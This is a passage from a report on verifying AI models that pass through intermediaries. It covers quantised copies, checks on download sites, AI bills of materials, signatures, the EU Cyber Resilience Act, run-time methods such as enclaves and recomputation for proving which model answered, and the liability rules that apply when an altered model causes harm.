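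By March 2026 OpenRouter was doing this automatically. *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) explains that the router re-scores hosts about every five minutes and moves outliers to the back of the queue for requests that include tools. Tool-call errors for GLM-5 fell by 88 percent. Oliva found no measurable harm to tool calls from quantisation alone and attributed the errors to the programs that read the model's calls. This fits vLLM's experience, but tool calls are only one part of a model's work. A 4-bit label also doesn't always mean that a host has altered the model. Castle's 4-bit Heron is an altered copy, but a host serving Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits may have changed nothing, because Moonshot AI releases those weights in int4, according to its *Kimi K2.6* card.

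Moonshot has since widened its test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, reports that many of the poor scores users noticed came from wrong sampling settings. The wider test checks those settings first, then covers image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers can expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is too much for most customers but not for a large host or a regulator. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release, and has promised a public leaderboard.

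A developer can stop publishing such comparisons at any time. MiniMax built a similar test, the MiniMax Provider Verifier, and published results for other companies' hosts between December 2025 and February 2026. In January it recorded that the host GMI Cloud, reached through OpenRouter, eventually answered only 83.72 percent of requests, while every other host answered more than 99 percent. The rounds from April to June list only MiniMax's own endpoint. A regulator that wants continuous figures would have to run the tests itself or require developers to keep publishing their results.

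### What a download site can check

Hugging Face takes the licence label on a model's page directly from the card's metadata, as Jewitt and colleagues explain, so visitors see whatever the uploader typed. A download site could automate several checks. It could refuse an upload with a blank licence or parent field, as long as original models can answer "none". It could check that the named parent exists, search the folder for the licence text, and warn the uploader when the new label is looser than the parent's. It could also automatically copy the parent's licence, notices and record of changes into the new repository, which would have prevented several of the losses in Heron's chain.

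A site can also check some claims about the weights. Two identical files have the same hash, a short code computed from their contents, so a site can recognise an unaltered copy under a new name. It could check a simple quantised copy by rounding the parent's weights with the same method and comparing the numbers. For fine-tuned and merged models, researchers are developing tests that look for traces of a parent in the weights or behaviour. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses the harder problem of determining which of two related models came first, and *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a way to fill in missing metadata.

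These methods can suggest a parent model that the site can ask the uploader about, but a site that relabelled models automatically would sometimes accuse an honest uploader. They also need the parent's weights, or at least a fingerprint of them, for comparison, so they can't identify an unpublished parent. A match might also have legal consequences for the site, since it could count as knowledge under California's rule on image, video and audio models that lack the required marking.

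Checking the files cannot establish why someone trained a model or what data they used. The housing-law fine-tuner could name the right parent, include the Apache licence and describe the training data as "10,000 questions about tenancies". If a third of the answers in that data recommended one company's insurance, the upload would still pass every check described here. Someone would have to question the model about insurance to discover the bias.

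## Using bills of materials and signatures from software security

Uploaders wrote most of the records described so far, and readers have little way to check them. Software companies faced this problem earlier, because most programs contain many parts that other people wrote. Many companies now keep inventories of those parts and sign their releases, and several groups are adapting both practices to AI models.

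In March 2024 an engineer at Microsoft noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long. The cause was a backdoor in two versions of XZ Utils, a free compression program included in many Linux systems. A contributor had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust before adding it. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) calls the attack one of the most insidious of recent years and notes that the contributor is still anonymous. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, where other programmers might have spotted it. Companies had to find out quickly whether they were running either version.

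### What each tool does

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, the components inside those, and so on. A company can search it to find out whether a program contains a particular component. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners. Under it, an SBOM should give each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash and dependencies. If an entry is missing, the SBOM's author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

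The hash identifies the exact file. With SHA-256, a common algorithm, it is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. A user who has the right hash can therefore check a download. But an attacker who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it.

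A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. As *Sentry* (2025) describes for machine-learning files, the signing program computes the hash and signs it rather than the whole file. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

Sigstore, a free signing service, spares developers the work of keeping a private key safe for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and a component called Fulcio issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The developer's program signs the hash and discards the key. A public log called Rekor records the signature, so others can later see which account signed what, and when. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports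 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's release in 2021.

A large model is stored across many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, puts the hashes in one list and signs it. The tool works with Sigstore or with an ordinary key.

Signatures did not stop the XZ attack, because the attacker had permission to publish releases and signed the malicious ones with a valid key. Users also needed a record of how the package was built. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of rules for such records. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record identifies the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hash of each dependency. The record uses the in-toto format, which combines a claim, the hash of the file it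 describes, and a signature.

At SLSA's lowest build level, a record of the build only has to exist. At the second level, the build service signs the record, and at the third, the service must also prevent the people who start a build from tampering with the record. If Linux distributors had accepted XZ only with a record from an independent service that built it from the public source, the attacker would have had to put all the malicious code where others could read it.

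### The versions for AI

Both main formats for bills of materials now have fields for AI models. CycloneDX added them in 2023. SPDX 3.0 followed on 16 April 2024 with separate profiles for AI models and datasets (*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, 2025). The AI profile covers a model's identifiers, version, licence, architecture, training data and settings, and known limitations and risks. People call the resulting document an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM.

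The latest government guidance on bills of materials for AI, dated 12 May 2026, is from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026). It lists about 50 fields in seven groups, including hashes for the model and each dataset, the licence, the training methods and the model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it came from. A bill can list several producers for a model, so a fine-tuner can appear beside the original developer.

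The list covers some intermediaries' changes better than others. It includes input and output filters among its examples of security controls. It has no field for a system prompt or numerical precision, although an author could add either to a general description. CISA's July baseline also applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields.

The G7 agencies call their fields "minimum elements" but also state that none is mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson object that an optional list can't serve as a minimum. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. They propose a shorter list with separate entries for a model's supplier (whoever the company got it from) and its origin (the organisation that created it). That distinction would help a customer who buys a Chinese model from an American host. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests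 in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following the G7 guidance could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act.

### How widely people use them

Bills of materials are well established for ordinary software. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 related standards and regulations in June 2026. They describe practice for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) as "nascent". Several companies sell AIBOM tools, and Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally. Nobody seems to have counted how many models come with an AIBOM.

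*AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the low uptake to limited awareness, immature tools and confusion between partly incompatible formats. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) likewise found few practical tools that could produce an SPDX 3.0 record automatically, and built one.

Signing has spread much faster for software packages than for models. Developers who do sign models often sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that this leaves templates and configuration files open to later changes, and reports that signing a whole release is rare on open model sites. The faulty Kimi K2 template showed that these files matter even without an attack.

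### A record for a quantised fine-tune

Suppose a company called Fairlet fine-tunes a model called Heron 70B on housing law, quantises the result to four bits and publishes it as TenantLaw 70B. The model's bill of materials could contain the following fields. The names and hashes are invented. Each hash is shortened and covers a list of all the files concerned.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Version 1.0, written and signed by Fairlet on 2 December 2026, after training |
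| Model | TenantLaw 70B, version 1.0 |
| Producers | Heron Labs (original training), Fairlet (fine-tuning and quantisation) |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 |
| Parent | Heron 70B Instruct, release 2.1, 16-bit. SHA-256: 4be1…07d9 |
| Parent's training data | Unknown to Fairlet |
| Fairlet's training data | "tenancy-qa", version 3: 10,000 questions and answers by Fairlet's staff. File withheld. SHA-256: c82f…b6a0 |
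| Fine-tuned weights before quantisation | 16-bit. SHA-256: 71d5…e2f8 |
| Result | 4-bit (int4), by simple rounding. SHA-256: 0a96…5c3b |
| Template and settings files | SHA-256: e7c0…914d |
| Build record | Signed by the training platform. Lists the parent, training data and code by hash |

sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that scores bills of materials, maps the model to the CycloneDX component type "machine-learning-model" and the dataset to the type "data".

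A buyer can compute the hash of the 35-gigabyte TenantLaw download in a few minutes. If it matches 0a96…5c3b, the buyer has exactly the files that Fairlet signed. The buyer can also check the parent's hash against the one Heron Labs publishes. A match confirms that Fairlet has named a genuine release, but not that Fairlet started from it.

The quantisation is easier to verify. If Fairlet also supplies the 16-bit weights, the buyer can round them with the same program and should get the same 4-bit files. The record therefore needs a hash for the intermediate step.

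The hash of the training data commits Fairlet to a specific file. Fairlet keeps the file private, but if an auditor asks for it in 2028, Fairlet can't pass off a cleaned-up version, because its hash wouldn't match the recorded one. The auditor could then read the answers and find out whether a third of them recommend one company's insurance. But Fairlet could have recorded one file and trained on another. Only the training platform's signed record connects the parent model and the data to the result, and that record is the hardest entry to obtain. According to *AIBoMGen*, most mainstream training platforms have no way to show which data, code or settings a customer used.

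A hash mismatch can be harmless. Converting the weights to another file format changes the hash, even if every number stays the same. An intermediary that converts a model should therefore add its own entry, with the old hash as the parent. A customer who reaches TenantLaw through a host can't check any hash because the weights are on the host's computers, so that customer needs evidence produced while the model is running.

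### Where the analogy holds

Hashes and signatures can establish a model's identity and origin much as they do for any other software component. A hash identifies a set of weights even if someone renames the model, and a signature shows who vouched for the weights.

Bills of materials can also help with recalls. Suppose Heron Labs discovers that someone tampered with release 2.1 before publication. A company that stores its suppliers' bills of materials can search them for the release's hash, 4be1…07d9, and find TenantLaw, even though that name doesn't mention Heron. If any model in the chain has a blank parent field, however, the search would miss that model and everything derived from it.

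Repairing a model is harder than repairing software. Linux distributors responded to the XZ backdoor by reverting to an earlier version. Fairlet couldn't swap out the bad part of TenantLaw, because fine-tuning had adjusted Heron's own weights. It would have to fine-tune a sound version of Heron and repeat its tests on the result.

### Where a model differs from a program

A hash reveals nothing about how a program or a model behaves. For a program, though, an expert can read the source code, and security databases list known flaws by component and version. Nobody can read 70 billion weights in the same way. Changing one weight slightly produces a new hash but may not change any answers. A different temperature or system prompt can change many answers without changing the hash of the weights. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM shows what a system consists of but can't fully capture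 its behaviour at a particular moment.

One remedy is to sign test results as well. A tester could issue an in-toto statement that the model with hash 0a96…5c3b answered 83 percent of 2,000 housing questions correctly on 3 December. Nobody could later attach that score to other weights. The signature proves who made the claim, but not that it is true. CISA likewise says that checking the accuracy and completeness of bills of materials takes other methods. A signed score from an independent tester would therefore be much stronger evidence than one from Fairlet, though it would still cover only the questions asked.

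Training is also hard to repeat exactly. With many programs, a second party can check the build record without trusting whoever wrote it, by compiling the same source code and getting an identical file. Training involves vast numbers of additions on chips that may perform them in varying order, and the order affects rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. These differences build up, so a second run on the same data usually produces slightly different weights and an entirely different hash. Repeating the run would also be expensive.

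Buyers can rely on the training platform's signature, as SLSA does with build services. They then trust the platform, which has less reason than Fairlet to lie about Fairlet's data. This helps much less if the fine-tuner owns the training computers. Repeating the training run could still serve as a rough check, since the two models should score about the same on tests.

The analogy is weakest for components that change often. A company ships a program in versions, each with its own SBOM, but an intermediary can edit a system prompt in seconds. CISA describes the same problem with ordinary hosted software, where sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the provider and its customers. It suggests that customers could fetch snapshots automatically.

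Prompts are easy to hash, so an intermediary could record the hash of each new version in a public log and keep the text private. If a customer later complained about an answer from 9 July, a regulator could demand that day's prompt and check its hash against the log. Anyone who suspected that a short prompt read "Refer disputes to our own mediator" could hash that sentence and look for a match, but adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing prevents this. However, the log would not prove that the model received the recorded prompt.

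Opinions differ on how soon bills of materials can handle such changes. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes the main projects as already moving towards records that treat AI systems as changing over time and behaving differently depending on their settings and computing environment. Friedman and Leiserson think methods for managing risks that arise during operation are too immature to require of everyone. A bill of materials could sensibly cover the parts that rarely change, such as the weights and training data, with a dated notice of changes, including hashes, for prompts and filters.

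### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) (CRA) is the main EU law that requires bills of materials. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, which applies whether or not a system is connected. Duties to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. The table summarises the four main roles.

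| Role | Who it is | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Assess risks, design securely, keep an SBOM, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter |
| Importer | Brings a non-EU company's product onto the EU market | Check that the manufacturer has assessed the product, prepared the documentation and applied the CE mark |
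| Distributor | Passes on a product without changing it | Check the CE mark and accompanying documents |
| Open-source steward | An organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use | Keep a documented security policy and cooperate with authorities |

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. For ten years, manufacturers, importers and distributors must also be able to tell the authorities who supplied them with a product and whom they supplied. This information would help trace a bad component through several intermediaries.

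A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also inform whoever makes or maintains it and share details of any fix, as BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* explains.

The CRA doesn't require manufacturers to publish the SBOM, so customers may never see it. It is part of the technical documentation that authorities can inspect. It need only list the top-level components, whereas CISA's baseline also asks for the components inside those.

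An importer or distributor that sells the product under its own name, or substantially modifies it, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. *AI in every product*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of such a modification. That seems too broad as a general rule, because fine-tuning that changes only a chatbot's tone would hardly affect security. Fine-tuning probably would affect security if it made it easier for a malicious document to take control of the chatbot.

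### Whether the Act covers model weights

Under the CRA, only the parts of an information system made of "computer code" count as software. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) explains that this generally means source code or machine code, both of which are sets of instructions. Weights are numbers that a program uses in its calculations, so on that reading a file of weights alone is probably not software. Most releases also contain code, such as templates or loading scripts, which makes them harder to classify. According to the draft, later guidance may address how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. The Commission published the final version on 27 July, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) stresses that the guidance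 isn't binding.

The question matters less once someone builds the model into a product. CMS considers any business that does this and sells the product under its own name to be a manufacturer, whether it downloaded the weights or calls a commercial endpoint. CMS also expects that the SBOM will in practice need to cover the model.

Whether the CRA covers the intermediaries in this chain depends on how they deliver the model. The clothing company sells a phone app and runs an altered image model on its own servers. The app is a product, and the servers count as part of it because the company built them and the app can't work without them. The letting agency's chatbot runs on a website, and the CRA doesn't cover web applications that people only open in a browser, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. The CRA also doesn't normally cover a host that sells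 a general service to many customers, though a separate EU directive on network security covers larger cloud companies.

A developer or hobbyist who publishes weights without earning money from them would not be a manufacturer, even if weights were software. A download site doesn't place a product on the market merely by storing it. The site could be a steward if it also gives lasting support to open-source projects, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists steward status among the points an industry coalition still considers unresolved.

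Even where the CRA applies in full, it protects security, not the quality or neutrality of answers. Quantising a model can make it get deposit law wrong, but this does not normally make the product easier to attack, so the CRA would not require the manufacturer to tell users about the change.

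## Proving at run time which model answered

A host can download TenantLaw 70B, verify Fairlet's signature, and then use a cheaper model to answer customers. The signature stays valid because it applies only to the downloaded files, and nothing in a reply shows which files produced it. The host can also show customers the right hash, since anyone can copy it from Fairlet's page. To prove which model produced a reply, someone has to produce evidence while the model runs or keep enough information to repeat the calculation later.

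A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a given model computed a given reply, without revealing the weights, but it is far too slow for everyday use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model, so a 300-token answer would take about nine days. The methods below are fast enough to use, but each proves less.

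### Running the router in an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest. Even the operating system cannot read or change what happens inside, which shuts out the company that runs the machine. Xie and colleagues put the part of a router that handles messages into an enclave on Amazon's Nitro platform. A small program on the customer's computer checks the enclave before it sends anything:

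1. When the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash of the software loaded into it, called the measurement.
2. The customer's program sends the enclave a random number.
3. The enclave returns an attestation, a statement signed by the platform. It contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of the certificate for the encrypted connection.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and all three values, and sends the request only if they match.

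The random number stops the operator from replaying an old attestation, and the certificate hash keeps the operator from showing the customer a genuine enclave while receiving the request elsewhere.

A measurement is useful only if the customer knows which code it stands for. The operator therefore publishes the source code, and the customer reviews it, builds it and confirms that the result has the same measurement. A public log prevents the operator from showing different versions to different customers.

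This review is feasible only if the code is short. Xie and colleagues left accounts and billing outside the enclave, so the trusted relay has 851 lines. By a broader count it has 1,236, while a comparable gateway from the company OpenGradient has 10,434. The researchers also planted ten faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. That is encouraging, but besides the relay's code, a customer also has to trust the enclave toolkit, the compiler, the checking program and the platform itself.

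For a small request, the router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay added 3.7 outside an enclave, so the enclave's protection accounted for 2.0. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds, and a one-megabyte request added 52. Calls to real models took about a second.

If the check succeeds, the customer knows that the request reached an approved address and that neither it nor the reply was changed on the way. The operator cannot add an instruction or rewrite a tool call. It can still choose among the approved addresses and see the size and timing of messages, which can reveal some of the text.

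The check proves nothing about what happens at the address. Xie and colleagues assume that whoever runs the model is honest. One of the three services they connected to was OpenRouter, which is itself an ordinary router.

### Running the model in an enclave

To prove which weights produced an answer, the host has to run the model itself in an enclave, and the measured software has to check the weights against a fixed hash when it loads them. Without that check, the customer learns which program ran but not which model. For TenantLaw the hash would be 0a96…5c3b, so the attestation would show that the host loaded the file Fairlet signed. The measurement also has to cover any system prompt or filter, because the host could otherwise change it without changing the measurement.

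Enclaves slow a model down much less than zero-knowledge proofs do, as Cai and colleagues point out, but they need suitable hardware. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken enclaves by exploiting flaws in processors. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantee. This matters more here than in most uses of enclaves, because a dishonest host may have the machine in its own building.

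### Signing replies before they leave the developer

A developer that runs its own model could sign each reply so that customers can detect any changes made after signing. Luo, Zhang and colleagues built such a scheme, sign-c, for programs that act on a model's tool calls (*Rewriting the Response Path*, 2026). They cite a survey of 428 routers, nine of which inserted code into replies.

Signing every byte would be the simplest approach, but the signature fails even when a router makes only harmless formatting changes. A router that offers many companies' models in one format may reorder fields, change spacing or join the pieces of a streamed reply. For example, "tool: email, to: tenant" and "to: tenant, tool: email" mean the same to a program but have different hashes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, a byte-level signature failed when a relay reordered a single field.

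The scheme therefore covers only the parts of a reply that determine what the customer's program does next. These are the tool calls, in order and with their arguments, and the reason the reply ended. The signing software puts them into a standard form and signs

*b* = (session, turn, hash of the request, hash of the tool calls and end reason).

The session and turn numbers prevent a relay from reusing an old reply. A program on the customer's computer recomputes *b* and blocks the action if the signature doesn't match. The program must be set up in advance to expect signed replies from this developer, because otherwise a relay could remove the signature. It can get the developer's key directly from the developer's website or come with the key already installed. A relay that alters or removes the signed parts will then fail visibly.

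The scheme took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took a median of 17.8 seconds to reply. It rejected every altered reply in the coding tests and none of 694 genuine ones. The genuine replies included reordering and spacing changes, but none had been converted between companies' formats, which is a large part of a router's work.

Ordinary text is unsigned. That is fine for a coding assistant, where the danger lies in the commands, but it doesn't protect the tenant, because a router could change "your landlord must return it" to "your landlord may keep it" without affecting the signature. The signature also identifies only the signer, not which model produced the reply. If OpenAI used one key for all its models, a reply from the cheaper Luna might pass as one from Astra.

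### Receipts for declared changes

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a signature that covers the whole reply, including the text. The software first converts the reply to a standard form that ignores field order, spacing and different ways of writing the same number. For a streamed reply it computes a running hash, in which each value depends on the one before:

*hₙ* = hash(*hₙ₋₁*, hash of piece *n*).

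Removing, adding or swapping a piece changes the final value, which the sender signs.

An intermediary that makes an accepted change signs a receipt containing the hash of the message before the change, the hash after it and a label for the policy it applied. Suppose the letting agency sends a request with hash A. Northgate adds its safety prompt, which changes the hash to B, and signs a receipt for the change from A to B. The receipts must form a chain from the agency's request to the request the final signer accepted, and a change without a receipt breaks that chain.

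The receipt shows who changed the message, but the agency cannot tell from the hashes what the change was. Northgate could use "notice of changes, version 4" as its label so that the agency could look up the wording.

Guan says the scheme does not prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt added on the signer's side. It also works only if the final signer and every intermediary that edits messages take part. The median time to check a reply was between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds, but the prototype used a simulated model on a single computer.

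### Recording the route

A router may be allowed to use a fallback only under certain conditions. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, the customer specifies before sending a request where it may go first, which failures permit which fallback, how many attempts the router may make and which price list applies. Software in an enclave enforces these rules and signs a record at the end.

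Suppose the agency wants Heron 70B and accepts Heron 8B only after a timeout. The customer's software would treat these records as follows.

| Recorded route | Decision |
|---|---|
| Heron 70B answers | Accept |
| Heron 70B times out, then Heron 8B answers | Accept |
| Heron 8B answers straight away | Reject, because it may not go first |
| Heron 70B returns a permanent error, then Heron 8B answers | Reject, because only a timeout permits the fallback |
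| Heron 70B times out, then Heron 8B answers from an unapproved address | Reject |

The record also contains the number of tokens and the resulting charge:

charge = [input price × (input − cached) + cached price × cached + output price × output] ÷ 1,000,000,

where prices are per million tokens and cached tokens are inputs that the host had already processed. At $5 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output, a request with 4,000 input tokens, 1,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens costs 2.8 cents. This would expose a router that inflates a bill, but not a host that reports false counts to the router.

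The operator controls the network, so it can cheat by delaying traffic to Heron 70B until the request times out and triggers a fallback. Customers should therefore watch how often fallbacks occur. The operator can also withhold the record, in which case nobody can confirm which model produced the reply. Even when the record is available, it shows only which model the router requested, and the host may have run a different one.

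In tests on an ordinary computer, the design raised the 95th-percentile delay by 0.442 milliseconds. The researchers also sent 30 live requests through Amazon's enclaves. Each request had only one permitted route, so the fallback rules have worked only in tests with simulated hosts.

### Recomputing the reply

When a model's weights are open, a customer can repeat the host's calculation. The customer can reproduce the random draws because the program that generates them always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. In Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR, the host and the customer agree on a seed, and the customer later runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model.

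Many serving programs pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate:

total = model's score + temperature × noise.

The token with the highest total wins. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the trusted copy gives these values after "Your landlord".

| Next token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| must | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| may | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
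| cannot | 3.1 | −0.8 | 2.3 |

The trusted copy picks "must". If the host returned "may", the gap is only 0.1, which a different chip's rounding could explain. If it returned "cannot", the gap is 3.0, which rounding would very rarely produce. The test averages such gaps over many tokens.

With honest hosts, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit copies from genuine ones almost perfectly. Detecting an 8-bit copy, which the text-only tests mostly missed, takes a few thousand tokens. A host would also find it hard to disguise a substitute. When the researchers adjusted a 4-bit model's temperature to make its text look statistically normal, a simpler test failed but Token-DiFR still worked.

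The customer has to decide how much variation to accept. For one model, Qwen3-30B, switching between two legitimate serving programs caused gaps about as large as those caused by storing some intermediate results in eight bits. With a mixture of chips, the standard version of the test also failed to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

Checking takes less computing time than generating, because a model can read text three to five times as fast as it can write it, and a customer needs to check only a sample. But the customer needs the weights, so outsiders can't use the method to check a closed model. The host also has to accept the customer's seed and disclose how it draws tokens. Karvonen and colleagues are urging hosts to standardise this.

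At temperature zero there is no noise, so a customer can run the check without the host's help. In November 2025 the researchers did this with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit original, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of their gap, but customers might want to know about that change too. A dishonest host could defeat this version of the check by using the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

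A related method, Activation-DiFR, needs far less text. The host sends a compressed sample of the model's internal values with each reply, and two tokens are enough to detect a 4-bit copy. However, this shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A host could have a small model write the reply and the real one read it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would remove the savings from cheating, but reading is several times faster than writing, so some savings might remain.

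### What a buyer can get now

| Method | Whom the customer still has to trust | Who has to take part | Available now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router in an enclave | Platform maker, code reviewers, whoever runs the model | Router and customer | Yes, in a weaker form |
| Model in an enclave | Chip maker, code reviewers | Host and customer | Yes, for some models |
| Signed tool calls | Developer | Developer and customer | No |
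| Signed replies with receipts | Every signer | Final signer and every intermediary that edits | Prototype |
| Signed route record | Platform maker, code reviewers, host | Router and customer | Prototype |
| Recomputation with a seed | Whoever supplies the trusted copy | Host and customer | Free software, if the host cooperates |
| Recomputation at temperature zero | Whoever supplies the trusted copy | Customer only | Yes, for open weights |

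According to Xie and colleagues, the existing gateways OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala use enclaves but run larger software that can transform messages, and customers verify the gateways only after sending the request. OpenGradient's gateway also signs replies, but with its own key, so the signature can't show what a host did earlier. Luo and colleagues report that model companies attach no verifiable signatures of their own.

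A buyer of an open-weight model can therefore get fairly strong evidence today of which model answered, by choosing a host that runs it in an enclave or by recomputing a sample of its replies. A buyer of Claude or GPT-6 Astra cannot do either without the developer's help. Connecting directly to the developer removes the intermediaries, but the buyer loses the router's choice of models and still has to take the developer's word for which weights it ran.

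## Working out who is liable when an altered model causes harm

Evidence of which model answered helps an injured person's lawyer find out who changed what. Neither the EU nor the United States has a liability law written for AI intermediaries, so the lawyer must rely on general rules about defective products, negligence and false claims. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. In a negligence claim, the injured person must also show that the defendant was careless.

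### Which rules are in force

The main EU law is the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, also titled *Liability for defective products*, it replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that someone has substantially modified counts as new from the moment of the change. A chatbot launched in November 2026 and substantially modified in March 2027 should therefore fall under the new directive.

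EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing it. Austria will probably miss that deadline. Its draft was open for consultation until 12 November, and the government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Under long-standing EU case law, a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until Austria passes its law, an injured person there may have to sue under the old statute, which courts must read in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

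The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make claims based on carelessness easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, so these claims still follow each country's own law. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that the centrist parties supporting the Commission's president disagree about whether to revive the rules.

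In the United States, product liability and negligence are mostly state law, which the courts have developed case by case. California added a short statute on AI, AB 316. Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026. The most relevant federal bill is the AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it.

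Congress also has newer proposals, none of which is law. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and a bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy deals with hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

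### Whether there was a product

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It therefore covers the letting agency's website chatbot, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not. Free and open-source software is exempt if the supplier develops or supplies it outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model for free would normally be exempt. A company would not be exempt if it charges for the model, or if it takes users' personal data in return and uses it for more than security or compatibility.

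Information is not a product under the directive. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make the newspaper that printed it defective. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous advice would probably argue that the advice was information too, and the injured person would answer that the defect was in the software that produced it. The injured person's argument looks stronger because the directive expressly covers AI systems and their unexpected behaviour, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

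Liability also depends on the kind of harm. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify. If a tenant loses €900 because the agency's chatbot gets deposit law wrong, the tenant has no claim under the directive, though contract or consumer law may help. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. A company that sells one under its own brand has no-fault liability for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

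American courts are still deciding when software is a product. The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google.

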